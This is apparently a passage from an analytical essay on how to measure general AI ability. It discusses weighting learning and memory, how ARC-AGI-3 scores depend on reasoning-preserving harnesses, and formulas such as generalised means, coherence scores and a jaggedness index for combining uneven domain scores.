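One objection is that giving learning more weight rewards the same advantage twice, since a student who learns quickly will also know more by the time of the exam. This argument works well for people but is weaker for GPT-5, whose knowledge came from training that ended before its release. The 29 points it earned for knowledge, literacy and mathematics show how well OpenAI's training worked, but they are not evidence that the finished model can go on learning. The objection will become stronger if future systems acquire much of their knowledge while in use.

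Critics can also object that users need competence rather than a rate of learning, as a patient needs a surgeon who can already operate. This objection is stronger for short jobs than for long ones. Suppose one system handles 80% of a company's requests correctly and never improves, while another starts at 60% and gains two percentage points a week. The second system catches up after ten weeks, so the company should choose the first for a one-month contract and the second for a two-year contract. A score meant for both kinds of customer therefore has no single correct weight for learning.

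The hardest objection to answer is that any multiplier is arbitrary. The theories give a reason to count learning more heavily, but no basis for choosing whether to count it two, three or five times as much. Reporting learning separately avoids the problem, as long as nobody needs a single overall score.

### Long inputs, saved notes and search

GPT-5's zero in storage depends on the AGI Score's ban on external tools in the storage tests. If a grader let GPT-5 use saved notes and it passed every test, its total would rise by 10 points, or by 30 if storage were weighted at 30%. Giving storage more weight therefore makes the total depend more on this rule.

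Hendrycks and colleagues call such aids "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. Their main example is using very long inputs, such as an entire codebase, in place of lasting memory. This takes a lot of computation and can overload the model's attention.

Search is another example, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it hides two weaknesses. The model may be unable to retrieve facts reliably from its own training, and it lacks a private store of experience that grows over time. Looking up public facts can make up for unreliable recall, but a model can't use it to find out what a colleague said last Tuesday. A search engine could also cover private documents, but Hendrycks and colleagues say retrieving facts from a database is no substitute for learning.

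It is hard to draw the line between contortions and real abilities, though. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, using their strength in producing text to make up for weaker logic, which looks like a contortion by the same definition. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues counted GPT-5's results on the AGI Score's tests in "Auto" mode, which can use such reasoning. The need for extra computation can't separate the two cases, because step-by-step reasoning also requires it, and so does training a model.

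In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers discuss a human version of this problem. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, just as someone else would recall it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's memory, partly because it is always available and he trusts what it contains. A model's own notes could meet those conditions, but a web page it has never seen would not.

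Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any memory its makers have built in. They point out that companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and that outsiders may be unable to separate the model from its other components. Even if outsiders could test the model alone, its results would be a poor guide to how the product performs. The human brain also has distinct parts, but people don't test each one separately to decide whether someone is intelligent. The drawback of testing the whole system is that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the software around it. Burnell and colleagues compare this to concluding that someone becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

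They take the same approach to memory. They would ask how much a system retains, for how long and how accurately, rather than use terms such as "short-term memory" and "long-term memory", which describe mechanisms in the human brain. A system that saves notes could do well by those standards.

Notes also have limits. A model must record information before it is clear whether it will be needed, and must later identify when a relevant note exists. An editor's feel for one author's style, built up over years, is harder to write down than a client's address. Tests of that kind of learning would expose the weaknesses of notes without banning them. For ordinary recall, the AGI Score's rule seems too strict for measuring what a system can do, but reasonable for testing whether the model itself can learn.

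### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of memory

The best-known recent test of learning is ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs it, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The score depends on how many actions a player needs.

ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, without selecting for experience with puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

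By Chollet's standard, this is far more impressive than another high score in mathematics. But the comparison counts only actions within the game, while Chollet's formula also counts a system's earlier practice, which for Astra means all of its training. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike much of the real world, and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

Astra achieved those results with software that preserved its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a July 2026 experiment that had already shown how much this matters. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played the public games under two conditions. The official harness, the software that connects a model to the games, deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest material once the record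 of a game exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn.

OpenAI then kept the model's reasoning and summarized text instead of deleting it, a method called compaction. The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about one sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. The model was the same in both conditions, so most of its apparent inability to learn came from losing its own work.

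ARC Prize now reports results both with its standard harness, where a model keeps only its own notes, and with a "provider adapter", which uses a company's own methods for preserving reasoning. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the December results for three newer models, which the table combines with Astra's:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
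| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

ARC Prize's *Results*, the source of the last figure, does not specify the harness, but the figure is so far above Fable 5.2's standard result that it almost certainly comes from the adapter. If so, the choice of harness reverses the ranking, with Fable 5.2 leading GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness and trailing it by 2 with the adapter.

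For GPT-6 Astra, preserved reasoning also mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on OpenAI's reasoning effort setting. With the adapter, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with effort set to none.

The Next Web's headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with similar settings, though on a different set of games, so most of the difference between that and 99.9% probably comes from Astra being a better model that can make better use of what it remembers.

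According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" with companies using different settings, but considered it acceptable if the settings and costs were clear. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. An AGI Score could similarly include one storage result with notes and one without.

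Astra invented a compact shorthand for its notes on positions, rules and unfinished plans. In a separate test where it could also write and run code, it built programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding a path, then added one for combat and another for predicting the guards' movements. These programs were a kind of acquired skill stored outside the model. ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together, because the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

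The games also test exploration, which fixed puzzles don't. ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in the series, shows a few solved examples and asks for the answer to a new one. An October 2026 version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on it and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that gap may come from the harness, but a designer who wants to reward learning should be wary of relying on puzzles that a system can solve without exploring.

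### Learning that lasts

None of this counts toward the score for long-term storage. Within a game, preserved reasoning is more like working memory, because the earlier reasoning or a summary of it is still in the model's context.

*Continual Learning* argues that nobody can forecast when AI will acquire this ability, because scores are at zero and show no trend to extrapolate. That is fair, but a score near zero does not mean progress will be slow. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two models. By September, Astra had reached 62.7% with the standard harness.

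Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that lasting memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience. They give the example of a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can train without changing the original model. The main difficulty is that new learning tends to damage old knowledge, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues measured this damage in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They taught a language model new facts in several ways, then tested it on separate general knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after they retrained the whole model, by 71% with LoRA, and by only 11% when they updated just the few memory entries most relevant to the new facts. The model learned the new facts equally well with this last method. This is progress on retaining facts, but learning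 a new way of working is harder to confine to a few memory entries.

A system that kept learning would also complicate scoring. Two copies of the same model could start with identical AGI Scores and then spend a year in different jobs, one in a hospital and the other in a law firm. Their scores might then differ, so a grader would have to test each copy separately.

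## Combining uneven profiles into one number

After choosing the abilities, pass marks and weights, the designer of a score still has to combine the domain scores. The AGI Score is their sum, so a system with no lasting memory can still get 90 out of 100. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this case and compare a mind to an engine, which is "ultimately constrained by its weakest components." Their analogy is an argument against adding up the scores, because a broken fuel pump can stop an engine even when every other part works.

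### What an average assumes

A scoring rule is compensatory if strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. An average is completely compensatory. With equal weights, ten extra points in reasoning always offset a loss of ten points in memory, even if that loss reduces the memory score to zero. Unequal weights change how many points in one domain offset a point lost in another, but that number stays the same however uneven the profile becomes.

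Two imaginary systems are tested on reasoning and memory. The jagged one scores 90 in reasoning and 10 in memory, and the flat one scores 50 in both, so each averages 50.

Even if ten points meant the same amount of improvement in both domains, strength in one would not necessarily compensate for weakness in the other, as *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out. In legal research, for example, skill with numbers doesn't make up for a citation that nobody can trace.

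Whether a system's strengths can make up for its weaknesses depends on the work. Suppose the scores are chances of success, and the jagged system scores 0.9 on one ability and 0.1 on the other, while the flat system scores 0.5 on both. If half of all jobs need only reasoning and the other half need only memory, both systems succeed half the time, which matches their average score. If every job needs a reasoning step and then a memory step, the jagged system succeeds 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the time, and the flat one 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

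The essay *On Jaggedness* (2026) uses a model of this second kind, in which output is the product of performance on every task. The essay adds that people can take over the tasks an AI does badly. If a person with a 50% chance of success does the memory step, the jagged system's success rate rises to 45%, while the flat system's stays at 25%. The jagged system is therefore the better choice for working with a person, even though it does worse alone.

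### The generalised mean

Mathematicians have a family of averages that runs from fully compensatory to not compensatory at all. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* applies it to the AGI Score's domains:

Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how much a strength can offset a weakness. At p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic average. At p = 0.5, it takes the square roots of the jagged system's scores of 90 and 10, which are 9.49 and 3.16, averages them to get 6.32, and squares the result to get 40. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores, takes its place.

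| p | Name | Jagged system (90, 10) | Flat system (50, 50) | Value of a small gain in the jagged system's memory, compared with the same gain in its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | | 40 | 50 | 3 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 30 | 50 | 9 |
| −0.5 | | 22.5 | 50 | 27 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 18 | 50 | 81 |
| Towards −∞ | Minimum | 10 | 50 | No limit |

The last column shows how many points a system would have to gain in reasoning to make up for losing one in memory. Under the geometric mean, the jagged system would need about nine. The United Nations switched its Human Development Index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010, so that high income could no longer fully offset poor health.

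The case for doing something similar with AGI is that an average can hide a disastrous weakness. But the minimum changes only when the weakest domain does, and even the harmonic mean can fall almost to zero on an uneven profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* therefore calculates Mₚ for every p from −1 to 1 and takes the average height of the curve:

coherence score = ½ ∫ Mₚ dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

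The jagged system gets 31.5 and the flat one 50. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 24%, well below their ordinary averages. (These results come from the first version of GPT-5's scores, which averaged 58%.)

The paper also uses geometric means to combine the subtests within each domain. GPT-5's reasoning score then falls from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if the five subtests count equally. Its hearing, vision and speed scores fall from 60%, 40% and 30% to almost zero. The paper concludes that even 24% is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence.

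### What happens to a zero

That conclusion is too strong, because the results depend heavily on how the formula treats a score of zero. One zero makes a geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are. To avoid this, the paper replaces every zero with a floor of one in a million, which it describes as a minimal detectable competence. These are GPT-5's results with different floors, using the current domain scores:

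| Floor for long-term storage | Geometric mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 22% |
| One in a million | 15% | 23% |
| One in a thousand | 31% | 28% |
| One in a hundred | 39% | 36% |

GPT-5's geometric mean ranges from 0% to 39% depending on the floor, even though its underlying scores stay the same. The coherence score varies less, but it still rises by about half between the second row and the last. The paper's description of the floor is also ambiguous, because scores run from 0 to 100 in the main text and from 0 to 1 in an appendix. On the first scale, a floor of 0.000001 would be one hundred-millionth of the maximum score, and GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 10%. The published 16% fits the second scale.

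A floor of one in a million also implies more precision than the tests have. Graders award whole points, so the lowest domain score above zero is 10%, and a model that scores zero could still have a fair amount of ability. This matters even more within domains. GPT-5 scored zero for visual reasoning, for example, even though it came fairly close to passing part of one benchmark. Its 19% for reasoning comes largely from failing the card-sorting test, which is worth a single point. If it had passed, the same formula would have given it 76%.

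The first point in an empty domain therefore raises the coherence score far more than later points do. If GPT-5 earned one of the ten points for long-term storage, its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 58%, but its coherence score would rise from 23% to 48%. Two more points would add only another 6 percentage points. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* simulates a similar improvement in an imaginary "GPT-6?", raising storage to 30%, and presents the large increase as evidence for the value of improving the weakest ability. Some of that increase would be real progress, but much of it comes from moving the storage score off the floor.

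The range of p is another choice. With a zero in the profile, the curve is close to zero for most negative values of p, so including more of them mainly lowers the score. GPT-5 would get 45% if p ran from 0 to 1, and about 16% if it ran from −2 to 1. The paper argues for a moderate range that penalises imbalance without making the score collapse, which is sensible but doesn't justify choosing −1 to 1 over other moderate ranges.

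The engine analogy behind the method also has a problem. If a lack of lasting memory limited everything a machine could do, GPT-5 could not have earned full marks in mathematics. Some weaknesses, such as poor vision, already lower several domain scores, so a strict formula penalises them twice.

### Checking the measure against other benchmarks

The paper offers some evidence from other benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, one version of GPT-5 scored 18% and another 10%, both closer to GPT-5's 24% than to its 58%. GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

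This is weak support because it covers two models, with a different benchmark for each, and there is no reason a percentage on one set of puzzles should equal a percentage of general intelligence. A harder or easier benchmark would have matched a different formula. The agreement also disappears in the paper's second test, which applies the measure to 17 benchmarks. In that test, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gets a coherence score of 67%, but its ARC-AGI-2 score is 31.1%.

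The second test is more useful for showing that the formula can change a ranking. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has an ordinary average of 58.2% on the 17 benchmarks, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 56.5%. But Claude leads on the geometric mean of the same scores, with about 42% to GPT-5.1's 40%. The main reason is a test of understanding what is on a computer screen, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. A buyer who wants an agent to operate a computer should therefore prefer the geometric-mean ranking, but someone who wants help with contest mathematics has little reason to.

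### Minimums and pass marks

Taking the minimum avoids choosing p. It gives the jagged system a score of 10 and the flat one 50. But it gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero, so it doesn't show any of the progress between them.

Using the lowest domain score as the overall score is also sensitive to measurement error. Suppose a system's true score is 60 in all ten domains, and each measured score has a typical error of 5 points. The lowest measured score will then average about 52 by chance. Dividing a domain into smaller parts also tends to lower the overall score, because the weakest part can't be better than the whole.

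Scoring by the weakest ability gives people low scores too. If ten human abilities all correlate at 0.5, a typical person's weakest is about 1.1 standard deviations below average, or around the 14th percentile, which would be a misleading measure of an ordinary adult's intelligence.

*On Jaggedness* objects for a different reason. A regulator who waits for a very jagged system's weakest ability to match a person's will act late, because by then its other abilities will be far beyond human level. People often justify looking at the worst case as the cautious choice, but the essay calls acting this late "closer to the opposite of caution".

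Requiring a pass mark in every domain is less extreme because a system only has to be good enough in each one. With a pass mark of 40, the flat system passes both domains and the jagged one passes only reasoning. With a pass mark of 60, neither system qualifies, but the jagged one still passes reasoning while the flat one passes nothing. Scoring systems by the number of domains passed can therefore favour either one, depending on the pass mark.

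An AGI Score of 100 requires full marks in every ability, but below 100, strengths in some abilities can make up for weaknesses in others. A system that scores 90 is therefore not necessarily nine tenths of the way to AGI.

### Generality as success up to a level of difficulty

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) reports generality separately from capability. It defines a system as fully general if it can do every task up to some difficulty, even a low one. A chess program is capable but not general, and a simple household assistant could be general without being very capable.

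They start by plotting a system's success rate, ψ(h), at each difficulty, h. Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve. Spread, S, measures how far the curve departs from a clean step, with complete success up to some difficulty and complete failure above it:

S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

Generality is 1/S. Suppose the questions in both domains are spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10. The flat system answers every question up to difficulty 5 in both domains. Its capability is 5 and M is 12.5, so S = √(25 − 25) = 0 and its generality is infinite. The jagged system answers reasoning questions up to 9 and memory questions up to 1. Across both domains, it answers all questions up to difficulty 1 and half of those from 1 to 9. Its capability is also 5, but M is 20.5, so S = √(41 − 25) = 4 and its generality is 0.25.

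A third system answers half the questions at every difficulty in both domains. Its profile is flat, with 50 in each domain, but its spread is 5 and its generality is only 0.2. It is less general than the jagged system on this measure because it fails half the easy questions, which no average of its two domain scores could show.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found this kind of specialisation when they compared how well 48 people and 12 computer programs could continue series of letters. Two of the programs, which looked for arithmetic patterns, were highly capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series with such patterns but missed easy series of other kinds.

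The method requires a difficulty rating for every question, which the AGI Score's domain scores don't provide. The result also depends on how one measures difficulty. When the researchers compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers, a type of decision tree was the most general by one measure of difficulty and a support vector machine by another. Basing difficulty on what humans find hard would favour people, since AI models often fail at things people find easy.

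### Profiles and the jaggedness index

DeepMind's Cognitive Framework avoids aggregation by reporting ten percentiles and no total. If people average 50 on both tests with a standard deviation of 20, the jagged system is at the 98th percentile in reasoning and the 2nd in memory, and the flat one is at the 50th in both. Readers can see the difference and decide what it means for their purposes.

Although the framework does not combine scores into one number, it implies that an AGI must reach a pass mark in every faculty. Burnell and colleagues say that lagging behind people in even one faculty would show that a system cannot match the generality of human intelligence.

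A profile can also hide unevenness within a domain. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI models that answer one question well but give a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. Such a model can be good on average but hard to use, because users can't tell where it will fail.

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of the unevenness itself. They express each result as a distance from the human average, in human standard deviations, and cap it, for example at 3 in either direction. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these distances. In the two-test example, the jagged system's distances are +2 and −2, so its index is 2, and the flat system's index is 0.

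They illustrate the method with two Gemini models and two benchmarks, one of competition mathematics and one of visual puzzles:

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model did better on both of these tests, and its scores were more even because it improved more where the older model was weak. Two benchmarks are far too few to describe a whole model, and Morris and colleagues present the figures only as an example.

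The index has to accompany a measure of level, since a system that is equally bad at everything also scores 0. Because of the limit of 3, a model that exceeded it in every domain would score 0 too, even if some of its abilities were much further beyond human level than others.

### Strange intelligence

A more basic objection is that no formula can place such different minds on one scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that AI progresses along a line from narrow AI through human-level AGI to superintelligence. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and no correct way to sort and weight them.

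The two philosophers consider a score like the ones in this section, which combines a taxonomy, weights and a formula that penalises serious incompetence. They argue that any precise result would be arbitrary. If Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, some equally plausible Model Y will give a very different answer. GPT-5's results support their argument, since GPT-5 scores 57% with the average, 23% with the coherence measure and zero with the minimum.

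Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human-like patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to remain "strange", with superhuman insight alongside mistakes that few people would make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which leading systems manage some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a bizarre mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it, and that a high IQ score doesn't prove that a machine has broad abilities. They propose dropping the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence.

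Their argument is convincing against a precise scale but weaker against any ordering. Any formula that never penalises improvement must rank GPT-5 at least as high as GPT-4, as was the case with groupings and weights. The order is arbitrary only for pairs such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, where each system is better at something.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say that a single scale loses a lot of information when abilities are weakly correlated. The loss may be modest for the benchmarks on which language models show a strong general factor, but the objection is stronger when a score includes long-term memory, hearing and speed.

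Morris and colleagues draw a different conclusion from jaggedness. They keep the concept of AGI but redefine it as a floor, the level a system reaches across all its abilities, though some may exceed it. They think a system with a low enough floor is unlikely to have much effect on society, even with a few great strengths, because most useful work needs at least some memory and planning. Once the floor is high enough, strengths in particular fields could transform society before the floor reaches AGI.

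They therefore want forecasters to track both the floor and the spikes. This is more practical than abandoning the categories, but it has the same problems as using the minimum. Someone still has to choose which abilities count toward the floor, and a single badly designed test could keep it low.

### One number for tracking and forecasting

A score can be useful even if it doesn't measure one underlying thing. A consumer price index combines the prices of bread, rent and train fares in proportions that economists could reasonably dispute, but it still helps them compare one year with the next. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* likewise accepts that a score can predict a specific, limited outcome even if it doesn't reflect any one ability. A score's value for prediction depends on whether it has worked on new cases, which nobody has yet tested for the AGI Score.

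A fixed formula also lets people check one another's forecasts. The forecast "a public model will score above 95 by the end of 2028" is easier to prove wrong than "AI will be much more general by 2028." Morris and colleagues argue similarly that their index loses the detail of a profile but makes hypotheses about jaggedness easier to test.

For extrapolating a trend, the ordinary average has an advantage over stricter formulas because equal gains always count equally. When a model earned its first point for lasting memory, the average would rise by one point, but the coherence score would double, which a forecaster might mistake for a general acceleration. However, the average doesn't show when a model has scored zero in a domain, so it is worth publishing the lowest domain score beside it. For GPT-5, that would be "57, with a low of 0".

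The choice of formula matters less near the top of the scale. With ten equally weighted domains, a system that averages more than 95% can't score below 50% in any of them. A system that scores 100% in nine domains and 50% in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 95% and a geometric mean of 93%. So two forecasters who disagree about whether GPT-5 should get 57% or 23% could still agree, within a few points, on the score of a system close to full marks.
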